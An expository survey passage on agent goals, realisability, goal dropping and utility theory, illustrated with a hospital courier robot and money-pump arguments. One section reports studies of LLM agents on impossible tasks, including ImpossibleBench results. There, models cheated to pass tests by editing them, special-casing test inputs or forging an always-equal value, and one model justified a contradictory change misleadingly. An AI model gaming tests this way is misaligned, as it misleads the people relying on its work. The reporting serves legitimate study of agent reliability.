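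| The goal constrains something the agent cannot control | Dispatching software must get an ambulance moving, but only the ambulance staff can do that | Have the software issue an order and make the staff responsible for obeying it |
| The goal depends on the future | A gate must be open if no train will be in the crossing during the next few minutes | Weaken the goal's timing |
| Outside events can make the goal impossible | An ambulance must set out from nearby when none is free | Prevent those events, or add an exception to the goal |
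| The agent can put the goal off for ever without violating it | The courier must deliver the parcel "eventually" | Add a deadline |

Not all of these obstacles break goal realisability as defined here. The courier, for example, can always deliver, even without knowing whether door A is locked. An agent that acts without delay can still achieve a goal that has no deadline. A controller that worked the crossing gate directly could satisfy the gate goal by never closing the gate, although this would defeat the separate goal of keeping cars away from trains. Lack of control is more serious, because the agent then depends on someone else to set the variable correctly. Outside events break realisability most clearly, as when a locked door A makes delivery with return impossible.

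A real goal can have several of these problems at once. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's case study of the London Ambulance Service, the service had to respond to every urgent call by mobilising, within 3 minutes, an available ambulance that could reach the scene within 11 minutes. The dispatching software could not observe where the incident was, where the ambulances were or which were free, and it could not make an ambulance move. Sometimes no free ambulance would be near enough.

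The repairs divide the goal among several agents. A human assistant records the incident on a form, the software allocates an ambulance using that form and a database of ambulance positions, and the crew obeys the order. To address the shortage of ambulances, the repairs add a new goal that every location always has a free ambulance within 11 minutes. The software's own goal then makes an exception for when no such ambulance exists. This exception makes the software's job more realistic but doesn't increase the number of ambulances. If the new goal fails, the software can still satisfy its own goal while the caller waits.

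The repairs can also introduce false assumptions. The reverse-thrust example relies on the plane's wheels turning exactly when the plane is moving along the runway, but Letier and van Lamsweerde point out that a plane can aquaplane if the runway is wet. In the earlier *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that the goals, requirements and assumptions this kind of work produces are often "too ideal", and that some of them will probably be violated from time to time.

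### Achievable and believed achievable

A designer can check from outside whether an agent's goals are achievable, but the agent has only its beliefs to go on when it chooses them. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) therefore places conditions on the agent's beliefs. An agent's desires may conflict, but its goals must be consistent with each other, and it must believe that it can achieve them.

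Their model represents each world the agent thinks possible as a tree of futures, whose branches include the choices open to the agent. The agent believes it can achieve $p$ if every one of these trees has at least one branch on which $p$ eventually becomes true. With "optional" for "on at least one branch" and $\Diamond$ for "eventually", the condition is

$$\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p)\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p).$$

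The courier starts with two trees, one for each state of the lock. In the tree where door A is locked, no branch has the parcel in the ward and the robot back in the hall. So the courier cannot adopt delivery and return as a goal, even though the plan has an 80% chance of success. It can adopt the goal after checking door A and finding it unlocked.

Rao and Georgeff's condition is stricter than weak realisability, which needs only one good tree, but less strict than strong realisability, because the successful branch can be different in each tree. The earlier goal of delivering with 1 unit left, and also being back in the hall if door A is unlocked, meets the condition even though no policy guarantees it.

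The condition also permits impossible goals, because Rao and Georgeff's axioms require the agent's beliefs to be consistent but not true. Suppose the courier trusts yesterday's note that door A is unlocked. It then has only one tree, and one of the branches is a round trip through door A. The courier believes it can deliver and return, and this goal is consistent with its other goals, so it may adopt the goal on a day when the door is locked. Conversely, a courier that trusted a note saying "locked" could not adopt the goal on a day when the round trip would have been easy.

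Rao and Georgeff recognise this, and they introduce true belief as an extra axiom for what they call competent agents. They add that real agents will often find the axiom difficult to satisfy, because it covers beliefs about whether their intentions will succeed. That seems right, since an agent that was never wrong about the success of its own plans would need to know a great deal about other agents' plans.

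The consistency requirement applies to sets of goals. The courier can desire to make the delivery and to end the day with at least 4 units of battery, but it cannot do both, so it has to choose which desire becomes a goal.

### Dropping, suspending and replacing goals

An agent can adopt a goal and later find out that it is impossible. *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) describes an earlier framework in which an agent keeps a requested goal until the requester cancels it, even after learning that it has become impossible. The agent's goals then become inconsistent, so a theory needs some rule for these cases. The proposals differ a good deal in what they make the courier do when it has spent 1 unit finding that door A is locked and has 4 units left.

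The simplest rule for an unachievable goal is to drop it. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) specify when an agent may abandon a goal it is committed to. Their most stubborn agent, which they call fanatical, keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. A less stubborn agent may also drop a goal when some other specified condition no longer holds, such as its reason for wanting the goal.

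Rao and Georgeff describe a similar agent, which they call single-minded, but it keeps an intention only as long as it believes success is still possible. Suppose the courier believed door A was unlocked, and then heard that a porter *might* have locked it. A fanatical agent would continue the round trip because it doesn't yet believe the trip is impossible, but a single-minded agent would have to give it up because it no longer believes the trip is possible.

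Rao and Georgeff also describe a blindly committed agent, which keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. In their logic, an agent must believe that whatever it intends is possible, so a blindly committed courier could never believe that the round trip was impossible, whatever it found at door A. Another of their axioms rules out keeping an intention for ever, so the courier must eventually believe it has succeeded, even on a day when the door is locked and it hasn't made the trip.

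A courier that follows Cohen and Levesque's rule drops delivery and return as soon as it finds the door locked. The rule takes little computation, because the agent doesn't have to rank alternatives, and it stops the agent from wasting effort. But if delivery and return was its only goal, the agent now has no reason to do anything, so it stays in the hall with the parcel and 4 units of battery. This outcome has utility 0, while going through door B would have had utility 6. The rule also requires the agent to recognise that the goal is impossible, and as the last section explained, for some models no general method can establish this. The agent may therefore keep trying for a very long time before it drops the goal.

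Khan and Lespérance's agent instead keeps the goal on a list ordered by priority. Goals on the list may conflict, and the agent works out at every step which ones to pursue. It starts with all the futures that are possible given what it knows, then goes through the goals from most to least important. If some of the remaining futures satisfy a goal, the agent makes the goal active and discards the other futures. If none do, it leaves the goal inactive and moves to the next one.

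In one example, an agent wants, in descending order of priority, to be always rich, to get a PhD at some point, and to be always happy. The PhD is incompatible with each of the other two goals, so the agent at first pursues wealth and happiness. When it goes bankrupt, the first goal becomes impossible and the PhD becomes active. Happiness is still achievable, but it becomes inactive because it conflicts with the PhD.

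Suppose the courier's first goal is to deliver and return, and its second is only to deliver. Before checking the door, it pursues the first goal, because the round trip succeeds in some of the futures it thinks possible. Rao and Georgeff's courier was not allowed to adopt this goal at all. After finding the door locked, the courier makes the first goal inactive but keeps the second, so it goes through door B.

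Keeping inactive goals is most clearly useful when one goal blocks another. If the courier's first goal is delivery and its second is to end the day with at least 4 units of battery charge, it cannot pursue the second while delivery is still possible. If the ward closes just after the courier has checked the door, delivery becomes impossible and the battery goal becomes active. The courier has exactly 4 units left, so it can achieve this goal by staying where it is. An agent that had dropped the battery goal earlier would have no reason to stay.

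A goal that is impossible in itself, by contrast, can't become active again. Khan and Lespérance model what the agent knows, which is always true, and they count a goal as impossible only if it fails in every possible future. In the courier example the lock never changes during a run, so once the robot knows that door A is locked, the round trip stays inactive until the run ends. If the model included a porter who might unlock the door later, the round trip would stay active, because at least one possible future would still contain it. The robot would have no reason to give up a goal that was merely very unlikely, and it might keep waiting for a porter who never came.

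This approach has two main drawbacks. The agent recomputes its active goals after every action, and Khan and Lespérance accept that one could call this wasteful. It also abandons goals that it has neither achieved nor found impossible, as it did with happiness. For this reason, they describe their agent as idealised. The approach also still requires someone to rank the goals.

The remaining proposal is to rank outcomes with the goal at the top, so that the agent always has something to fall back on. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee but finds the coffee maker broken, and ought to know that tea is the next best thing. He takes up Wellman and Doyle's complaint that a goal alone doesn't help an agent choose a substitute, and illustrates it with an agent told to deliver parts A and B by 5 p.m. If the agent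 can't find part B, it needs a ranking of outcomes to decide whether to deliver A alone, deliver other parts, or wait until next week.

Boutilier writes $I(B\mid A)$ for "ideally $B$, given $A$", which holds when $B$ is true in all the best worlds where $A$ is true. Applied carelessly, this can give the courier a goal it cannot achieve, because the best world where door A is locked might be one where the parcel is in the ward and the robot is back in the hall. Boutilier notes that ideal goals do not depend on what the agent can do, and he then introduces a second notion that does. If we rank only the outcomes the courier can still bring about, the best is delivery without return, which is worth 6 and goes through door B.

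An agent like this doesn't need goal realisability. If it has finitely many policies and can rank them, at least one is as good as any other, even when none achieves what the agent would like most. But the ranking can be hard to obtain. Boutilier points out that calibrating a user's preferences completely takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds, which for a hospital with 30 doors would be more than a billion. Modellers avoid this by assuming that most facts don't matter, and in the courier example only three outcomes do. Boutilier's own shortcut is to assume that the user has no preferences beyond those stated, but the agent will then be indifferent to anything the user forgot to mention. Wellman and Doyle also concede that utilities, although a better basis for choosing actions, lack many of the computational advantages of goals.

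### What AI agents do with impossible tasks

Agents built on large language models have no explicit rules of this kind, so researchers have to give them impossible tasks to see what they do. An agent can go wrong by failing to recognise that a task is impossible, by giving up on one that is possible, or by producing a result that only looks like success. The evidence on these three failures is uneven.

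Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, measured whether agents recognise tasks they cannot complete. They had three models attempt 2,327 tasks from four benchmarks for agents that use software tools. For each task that all three models solved, the researchers removed the tools that every successful run had used. A payment task might lose its payment tool, for example. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's terms, the agent could no longer control or observe something the goal depended on. This produced 1,036 tasks. Annotators examined 283 and confirmed that 268, about 95%, were impossible.

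The researchers then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to answer with a stop signal if it wasn't. For five of these models, the table shows the percentage of impossible tasks that each carried on with anyway.

| Model | Average over the four benchmarks | Lowest and highest benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 13.0% to 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.2% to 31.0% |
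| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 25.8% to 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 28.8% to 93.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 49.7% to 97.2% |

About 5% of the tasks were probably feasible, so carrying on was sometimes correct, but this can explain only a small part of these rates. The rates might also be higher for agents that are not asked to consider whether the task is possible. Most models did worst on $\tau$-bench, a set of long customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer chains of tool use make it harder to notice that one link is missing.

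On impossible tasks, models used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) when they continued and failed as when they stopped. This ratio doesn't exactly measure the tokens saved by stopping early, because the two averages come from different tasks, and the tasks on which a model failed to notice the problem may have been longer anyway.

Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone. When it only planned and another model carried out the plan, the rate fell to 4.1% with GPT-5.5 and 2.6% with GPT-OSS-120B. A planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before either model uses a tool, which may be why it detects that one is missing. Larger models were not consistently better. The largest Qwen3.5 model did better than the smallest, but Llama 3.1 405B wrongly continued more often than Llama 3.1 70B.

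Cheng and colleagues also report that models often completed the impossible tasks correctly, perhaps because they had memorised answers from public benchmarks. I would be careful with their counts.

For GPT-5.5 on the BFCL benchmark, 106 of 445 tasks are listed as correct completions. That is 23.8%, exactly the rate at which the model wrongly continued on that benchmark. The figures for the other models and benchmarks match in the same way, so the counts seem to include every task on which a model continued, whether or not its answer was right. A manual check of 100 such cases is more informative, as in 91 of them the model had given a final answer without using any of the required tools.

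Giving up wrongly is harder to assess. A system that refused every task would never wrongly continue, so the 2.6% rate could come from good judgement or from a planner that refuses too readily. An agent can limit wrongful refusals by testing whether a task is impossible before abandoning it. In the computer-use agent described in *CURA* (2026), the planner's instructions warn that a task may need software or hardware that doesn't exist. If the planner flags a task as possibly impossible for this reason, it records why but still writes a plan, and a second component attempts the task before confirming that it is impossible. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's rule and has the same drawback, since the agent spends effort on hopeless tasks.

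Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, studied agents that satisfy the test without achieving the goal. They took 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repair tasks for real software from SWE-bench, and made two impossible versions of each. In one, they changed the expected answer in a single test so that a correct program would fail. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They instructed the models to give the written specification priority and not to modify the tests. Any program that passed must therefore have violated the specification, and they count every pass as cheating.

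GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered test. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second. In one case GPT-5 created a value that compared as equal to any string, so two contradictory tests both passed. The study covered only models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since replaced.

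The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, each cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts, one of which told them to pass all the tests. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

The main experiment on the SWE-bench tasks already used a strict prompt of this kind, but it also made the models keep working for a fixed number of turns and told them when a submission had failed. When Zhong and colleagues let a model end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. So in many of these cases the models could apparently recognise the problem but had no effective way to act on it. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.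 Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped slightly when models had the option to stop, which is some evidence that they occasionally used it when they should have kept going.

Hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating to nearly zero, but they then did worse on the original tasks. Letting them read the tests without editing them restored their performance and stopped them from cheating by rewriting the tests, but not by writing programs that recognised the tests. Two Claude models that reviewed the transcripts afterwards caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve realistic software. In one case that the reviewer missed, Claude Opus 4.1 justified a change that contradicted its task by saying the change preserved compatibility with older code.

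## From a transitive preference ordering to a utility function

An agent that cannot reach its goal can still act sensibly if it has a ranking of outcomes, as the courier does when it finds door A locked and settles for delivery without return. Preference by utility also requires every option to have a number, with the numbers in the same order as the ranking. Such numbers exist for every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, but some rankings of infinitely many options have none.

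### Why numbers imply an ordering

Write $x\succsim y$ if the agent likes $x$ at least as much as $y$. It prefers $x$ to $y$, written $x\succ y$, if $x\succsim y$ but not $y\succsim x$. It is indifferent, written $x\sim y$, if both hold, and it has no view about how they compare if neither does. A utility function $u$ represents these preferences when

$$x\succsim y \iff u(x)\ge u(y)\quad\text{for all } x,y\in X.$$

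As the first section explained, the preferences of an agent with a utility function must form a weak order, because the relation $\ge$ between numbers is complete and transitive. If an agent's preferences lack either property, no choice of numbers will make the agent satisfy the axiom.

Reasonable ways of forming preferences can fail to be complete or transitive. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) gives the example of a parent who counts one option as at least as good as another only if all the children do, and so has no view on any pair that the children disagree about. Deciding by majority can break transitivity. Suppose a hospital compares three robots, P, Q and R, on speed, battery life and price. From best to worst, the order is P, Q, R on speed, Q, R, P on battery life, and R, P, Q on price. P ranks above Q on two of the three criteria, Q above R on two,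 and R above P on two. The majority preference is therefore a cycle, even though the ranking on each criterion is transitive.

### Finitely many options

For the converse, let $X$ be finite and let $\succsim$ be a weak order. Give each option a score equal to the number of options it is at least as good as:

$$L(x)=\{\,y\in X : x\succsim y\,\},\qquad u(x)=|L(x)|.$$

Suppose $x\succsim y$. By transitivity, $x$ is at least as good as everything that $y$ is at least as good as, so $L(y)\subseteq L(x)$ and $u(x)\ge u(y)$. If the agent strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, then $L(x)$ also contains $x$, which is not in $L(y)$, so $u(x)>u(y)$.

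Conversely, suppose $u(x)\ge u(y)$. The agent can't prefer $y$ to $x$, because $y$ would then have the higher score, so $x\succsim y$ by completeness. This proves that every weak order on a finite set has a utility function.

Here are the scores for the courier:

| Outcome | At least as good as | Score | Utility used so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery and return | all three outcomes | 3 | 10 |
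| Delivery only | itself and no delivery | 2 | 6 |
| No delivery | itself | 1 | 0 |

Both columns of numbers represent the same preferences, and so does any other column that ranks the outcomes in the same order. The sizes of the differences between the numbers matter only when the agent has to weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove the theorem slightly differently. They remove the worst options and give them utility 1, remove the worst of what is left and give them 2, and so on. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter of an economics book, illustrates the idea with an agent who lists her options on lined paper, with better options in higher rows and equally good ones in the same row. Any numbering of the rows that increases up the page is a utility function. The chapter warns against thinking that she picks a banana over an apple *because*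 the banana has more utility, since the number only records where the banana is on the list.

Without transitivity, the scores no longer represent the hospital's preferences. In the cycle of robots P, Q and R, each is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2. Equal scores would mean the hospital is indifferent between the robots, but it strictly prefers one robot in each pair.

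### Infinitely many options

Counting fails when an option is at least as good as infinitely many others, but we can weight the options instead if $X$ is countable, meaning that its options can be listed as $x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots$. We give the $k$th option a weight of $2^{-k}$ and define $u(x)$ as the total weight of the options that $x$ is at least as good as. The weights add up to no more than 1, so $u(x)$ is always finite, and the proof above works as before. Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, reach the same result by going through the list and giving each new option a number that fits among those already assigned, which is always possible because there is another number between any two.

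A utility function may need fractional values. In an exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein, someone prefers every even number to every odd number, and otherwise prefers larger numbers. The utilities of 1, 3, 5 and the other odd numbers must keep increasing but stay below the utility of 2. Whole numbers can't represent these preferences, because there are only finitely many of them between $u(1)$ and $u(2)$. Utilities of $1-1/n$ for each odd $n$ and $n$ for each even $n$ do represent them.

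If $X$ is uncountable, so that no list can include every option, a weak order needs an extra property to have a utility function. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) states the classical condition, due to Birkhoff and Debreu, that a utility function exists exactly when $X$ has a countable order-dense subset. This is a countable set $Z\subseteq X$ such that whenever $x\succ y$, some $z\in Z$ satisfies $x\succsim z\succsim y$. For example, if the courier's battery could be at any level from 0 to 5 and more charge were always better, the fractions in that range would form such a set.

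Continuity is often an easier condition to check. Preferences are continuous if, whenever the agent prefers $x$ to $y$, it also prefers every option close enough to $x$ over every option close enough to $y$. Dean gives Debreu's theorem that a continuous weak order has a continuous utility function if some countable set of options comes arbitrarily close to every option.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a utility function to exist. One of Dean's examples of discontinuous preferences is the game show *The Price Is Right*, where the winning guess is the closest one that isn't above the true price. A guess of exactly the right price is best, but a guess a fraction higher loses. These preferences still have a utility function, which equals the guess if it isn't too high and −1 otherwise.

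Even with a utility function, the agent may have no best option. Suppose the courier has to leave after noon and wants to leave as early as possible. Whatever time it picks, there is an earlier one that is still after noon. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that a weak order on a finite set always has a best option. An infinite set is guaranteed to have one if the preferences are continuous and the set is compact, which for a range of times means that it includes its endpoints.

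### A weak order without a utility function

Suppose the courier ranks outcomes first by how early it delivers the parcel, and uses the remaining battery only to break ties. Such preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. They are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them if both time and battery can be any real number in some range.

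Suppose a utility function $u$ did represent these preferences. For each delivery time $t$, the courier prefers delivering with a full battery to delivering with an empty one, so $u(t,5)>u(t,0)$, and the numbers between these two utilities form an interval. If $t$ is earlier than $t'$, the courier prefers delivering at $t$ with an empty battery to delivering at $t'$ with a full one, so the interval for $t$ lies entirely above the interval for $t'$. No two intervals overlap, and each contains a rational number, so there must be at least as many rational numbers as delivery times. But the rational numbers are countable and the delivery times are not, so no such $u$ exists.

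The order-dense condition fails for the same reason. Any option ranked between a full and an empty battery at time $t$ must also be delivered at time $t$, so an order-dense set would need at least one option for every time.

The proof compares only full and empty batteries, so a tie-breaker with just two values is enough to rule out a utility function. Dean's version of the proof has exactly this form. But the ranking must make infinitely fine distinctions in the first feature. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a filmgoer choosing among 2,000 seats in 40 rows of 50, who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. These preferences are also lexicographic, but $50\times\text{row}-\text{column}+1$ is a utility function for them. The courier's preferences would have one too if it rounded times to the nearest minute. Its utility could be a tenth of the remaining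 battery minus the number of minutes before delivery, because the battery then adds at most 0.5 and can never outweigh a minute.

A real robot stores its measurements with limited precision, so this counterexample is more of a problem for the mathematical model than for the robot. Lexicographic preferences are also easy to act on. Mandler proposes measuring how hard preferences are to represent by the number of yes-or-no criteria the agent must check in order, and he shows that $n$ ranks need only $\log_2 n$ criteria, rounded up. The courier can rank its three outcomes with two criteria, first whether it delivered and returned, then whether it delivered at all. The filmgoer needs eleven criteria to rank 2,000 seats.

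### Incomplete preferences

Suppose the courier takes instructions from a nurse, who cares only whether the parcel arrives, and a technician, who cares only whether the robot ends up in the hall. The courier counts one outcome as at least as good as another only if both of them do. Delivery and return is better than both delivery only and staying in the hall with the parcel. But the courier cannot compare delivery only with staying, because the nurse and the technician disagree.

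This gap in the courier's preferences differs from indifference. Suppose the nurse also prefers the parcel sooner. The courier then prefers prompt delivery to late delivery, but it can't compare either with staying in the hall. If it were indifferent between staying and each kind of delivery, transitivity would make prompt and late delivery equally good. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses this insensitivity to small changes to distinguish a gap in an agent's preferences from indifference.

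A utility function can still represent incomplete preferences in one direction, so that $u(x)>u(y)$ whenever $x\succ y$, and $u(x)=u(y)$ whenever $x\sim y$. The scores from the finite proof do this, because the proof uses completeness only for the converse. Delivery and return scores 3, while delivery only and staying each score 1. By Szpilrajn's theorem, which Dean states, one can extend any transitive preferences to complete ones without reversing any strict preference, so scores of 3, 2, 1 and 3, 1, 2 would also work here. An agent that maximises any of these functions will never pass over an option it prefers to the one it chooses. But one can't recover the preferences from the numbers, because each function adds a tie or a ranking that the courier doesn't have.

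A set of utility functions avoids this. The agent has $x\succsim y$ exactly when $u(x)\ge u(y)$ for *every* $u$ in the set. In the courier's case, the set contains one function for the nurse and one for the technician. As Mandler notes, work by Ok and others shows that some such set exists for any transitive preferences under which each option is at least as good as itself. But with several utilities, "choose an option of highest utility" no longer makes sense. The usual replacement is to choose an option to which the agent prefers no other available option. Often several options qualify.

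*Preferences and Utility*, another section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, justifies completeness by saying that an agent must act, and that by acting it explicitly or implicitly prefers one outcome to another. I don't find this convincing. If the courier has to act and stays in the hall, that doesn't show that it would stay there again tomorrow, or that a slightly faster delivery would have been worse than staying.

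### Indifference that is not transitive

An agent can compare every pair of options and still lack a weak order. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied agents that notice a difference only if it is large enough, and Osborne and Rubinstein set a version of his model as an exercise. Each option $x$ has a value $v(x)$. The agent prefers $x$ to $y$ if $v(x)-v(y)>1$, and is indifferent between them if their values differ by at most 1.

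Suppose the courier's battery gauge detects only differences of more than 1 unit, and three routes would leave the battery with 1, 2 and 3 units. The courier is indifferent between the first and second routes and between the second and third, but it prefers the third to the first. Its strict preferences are transitive, because two differences of more than 1 add up to more than 2, but its indifference is not. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give all three routes the same number and also give the third a higher number than the first.

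The values $v$ represent these preferences only together with the threshold, so the sizes of the differences between values matter as well as their order. Squaring the values gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the order the same, but with a threshold of 1 the agent would now notice every difference.

Thresholds can also lead to cycles of strict preference. Suppose the routes that use more battery are quicker, and a designer tells the courier to take the quicker route when the gauge shows no difference. The courier then prefers finishing with 1 unit to finishing with 2, and 2 to 3, but still prefers 3 to 1. *Money-Pump Arguments* has a similar case about sugar in coffee. The drinker can't taste a difference of one lump, and in that case she prefers less sugar, but she prefers three lumps to one.

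### Goals as preferences

The simplest way to turn a goal $G$ into a preference is to give every state in $G$ utility 1 and every other state utility 0. This always produces a weak order, but two ranks are often too coarse, as the first section showed.

It also doesn't specify how to combine goals. The obvious extension is to treat every state in which a goal holds as at least as good as every state in which it doesn't. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) prove that an agent with several logically independent goals of this sort must be indifferent between all partial successes. Suppose the courier's goals are to deliver and to be back in the hall. Delivering without returning must be at least as good as staying in the hall, since only delivering achieves the first goal. Staying must also be at least as good as delivering without returning, since only staying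 achieves the second. The courier would have to be indifferent between the two, although its utility is 6 for delivering without returning and 0 for staying.

Wellman and Doyle's "all else being equal" definition of a goal avoids this. To state it exactly, describe each outcome by whether it achieves goal $\gamma$ and by a list $r$ of its remaining features. Then $\gamma$ is a goal if

$$(\gamma,r)\succsim(\neg\gamma,r)\quad\text{for every } r \text{ for which both outcomes are possible.}$$

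It is a strict goal if the preference is strict for at least one $r$. The courier's utilities satisfy this for both goals:

| Parcel delivered | Robot in the hall | Courier's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 10 |
| yes | no | 6 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| no | no | 0 |

Delivering the parcel raises utility from 0 to 10 if the robot is in the hall and from 0 to 6 if it is elsewhere. Being in the hall raises utility from 6 to 10 if the parcel is delivered and makes no difference otherwise. Delivering the parcel and being in the hall are therefore both strict goals.

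On this reading, the preference ordering is no longer complete. The two goals alone imply that achieving both is at least as good as achieving either, and that achieving either is at least as good as achieving neither. They don't determine whether it is better to deliver without returning or to stay in the hall. Wellman and Doyle accept that goals therefore can't prescribe a unique choice in every case, and that someone must also specify how strongly the agent prefers one goal to another.

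Whether something is a goal also depends on how one describes the outcomes. In an example from Wellman and Doyle, a man likes to wear a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise, so neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal. But we could replace "it is raining on me" in the description with two features, "I have a raincoat on and am not in the rain" and "I have no raincoat on and am not in the rain". He then can't put on or take off the raincoat in dry weather without changing one of these features, so the only comparisons left are those in the rain, and wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest using a more basic goal, such as staying dry, or making the goal conditional on rain.

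A planner that splits goals into subgoals can also go wrong. Suppose the courier should bring a ward both a medicine and its dosing instructions. From best to worst, the outcomes are bringing both, bringing neither, bringing only the medicine, and bringing only the instructions. Bringing both is a goal, but Doyle and colleagues show that under this ordering neither delivery is a goal by itself. If the courier treated them as two separate goals and its battery ran out after the first, it would leave the ward worse off than if it had brought nothing.

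### Exploiting an agent with cyclic preferences

The best-known argument for transitivity is that a trader could exploit an agent whose preferences are not transitive. Suppose the courier can give up battery charge to swap jobs. It prefers a ward job to a laboratory job, a laboratory job to a pharmacy job, and a pharmacy job to a ward job, each strongly enough to give up 1 unit of battery for the job it prefers.

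| Trade | Job afterwards | Battery afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | ward | 5 |
| Ward for pharmacy | pharmacy | 4 |
| Pharmacy for laboratory | laboratory | 3 |
| Laboratory for ward | ward | 2 |

After three trades, the courier has the job it started with and 3 fewer units, and it can no longer get through door B. This is called a money pump because the trader could repeat the cycle until the agent had nothing left to give up.

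One reply is that a courier that knows all three offers in advance can avoid this loss by working backwards from the last. It would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with the ward job and 2 units. It prefers to keep the pharmacy job and 4 units, so it would refuse the second trade. It therefore makes only the first trade, giving up 1 unit for a job it prefers. If the trader had kept the offers secret, the courier's loss would show only that it knew less than the trader.

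Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a money pump that works even against agents that plan ahead. The trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, for up to three rounds. An agent that reasons backwards from the last round makes all three trades. But this reasoning assumes that the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice, which is doubtful.

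Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a scheme that doesn't need this assumption. Applied to the courier, which again starts with the ward job and 5 units, the offers are:

1. Pay 1 unit to keep the ward job and receive no more offers.
2. If it refuses, swap the ward job for the laboratory job for free.
3. If it refuses again, swap the ward job for the pharmacy job for free.

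The courier would accept the third offer, because it prefers the pharmacy job to the ward job. At the second offer, it would take the laboratory job over the pharmacy job. At the first offer, refusing to pay would therefore lead to the laboratory job, and the courier would rather pay 1 unit for the ward job. It ends with the ward job and 4 units, when it could have kept all 5 units by refusing every offer. Each choice it would make by this reasoning ends the trading, so it never has to rely on its judgement after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that a longer version could extract a million dollars from an agent whose preferences hold despite price differences of one cent.

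One objection is that the agent could refuse to pay. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that an agent that really prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, and so should be willing to give up something for it. A more serious objection is that the agent could make a plan at the start, such as refusing all three offers, and stick to it. Rabinowicz agrees that traders can't exploit such an agent but argues that rationality doesn't require it to stick to the plan, because rationality applies to each action separately. This matters less to an engineer, who could program the courier to follow its plan whether or not rationality requires it. But if the courier refuses the third offer, it keeps the ward job when it could have the pharmacy job, which it prefers, for free, and this violates the half of preference by utility that says how it chooses.

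The agent could also deny that its preferences form a cycle. Paying for a ward job it could have kept for free may be a different and worse outcome than just having the job. Redescribing outcomes like this can remove any cycle. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* reports John Broome's rule for limiting such redescription, which is to treat outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. *Money-Pump Arguments* has a similar rule. Both rules make the argument depend on a view about which preferences are rational, which transitivity alone doesn't supply.

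These schemes exploit cycles of strict preference, so they don't yet show that an agent needs a weak order. An agent with Luce's threshold might swap the route that leaves 3 units for the one that leaves 2, swap that for the one that leaves 1, and then pay to get the first route back. But it is indifferent about the first two swaps, so it doesn't have to make them.

The case against incomplete preferences has the same weakness. Suppose the courier can keep a prompt delivery or give it up for a choice between late delivery and staying in the hall. It has no preference between prompt delivery and staying, so it may give up the prompt delivery and then choose late delivery, which is clearly worse. But it may also choose to stay, and then it hasn't clearly lost anything. *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges that this is a poor way to exploit an agent, but argues that further principles about rational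 choice make compelling arguments for both completeness and transitivity possible.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

*Money-Pump Arguments* is about what rationality requires, and its argument doesn't depend on whether an agent is likely to meet such a trader, though this matters a great deal for predicting what AI systems will be like. Some researchers have argued that developers will work so hard to make advanced AI competent that it won't be exploitable, and that it will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides this argument into three claims and rejects them all.

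The argument first needs a money pump against every way of violating expected utility theory. Bales points out that there is none against violations of one of the theory's axioms for risky choices, also called continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but that isn't a guaranteed loss. He adds that others dispute the money pump argument for completeness in the case of AI, though he suspects it succeeds for his purposes.

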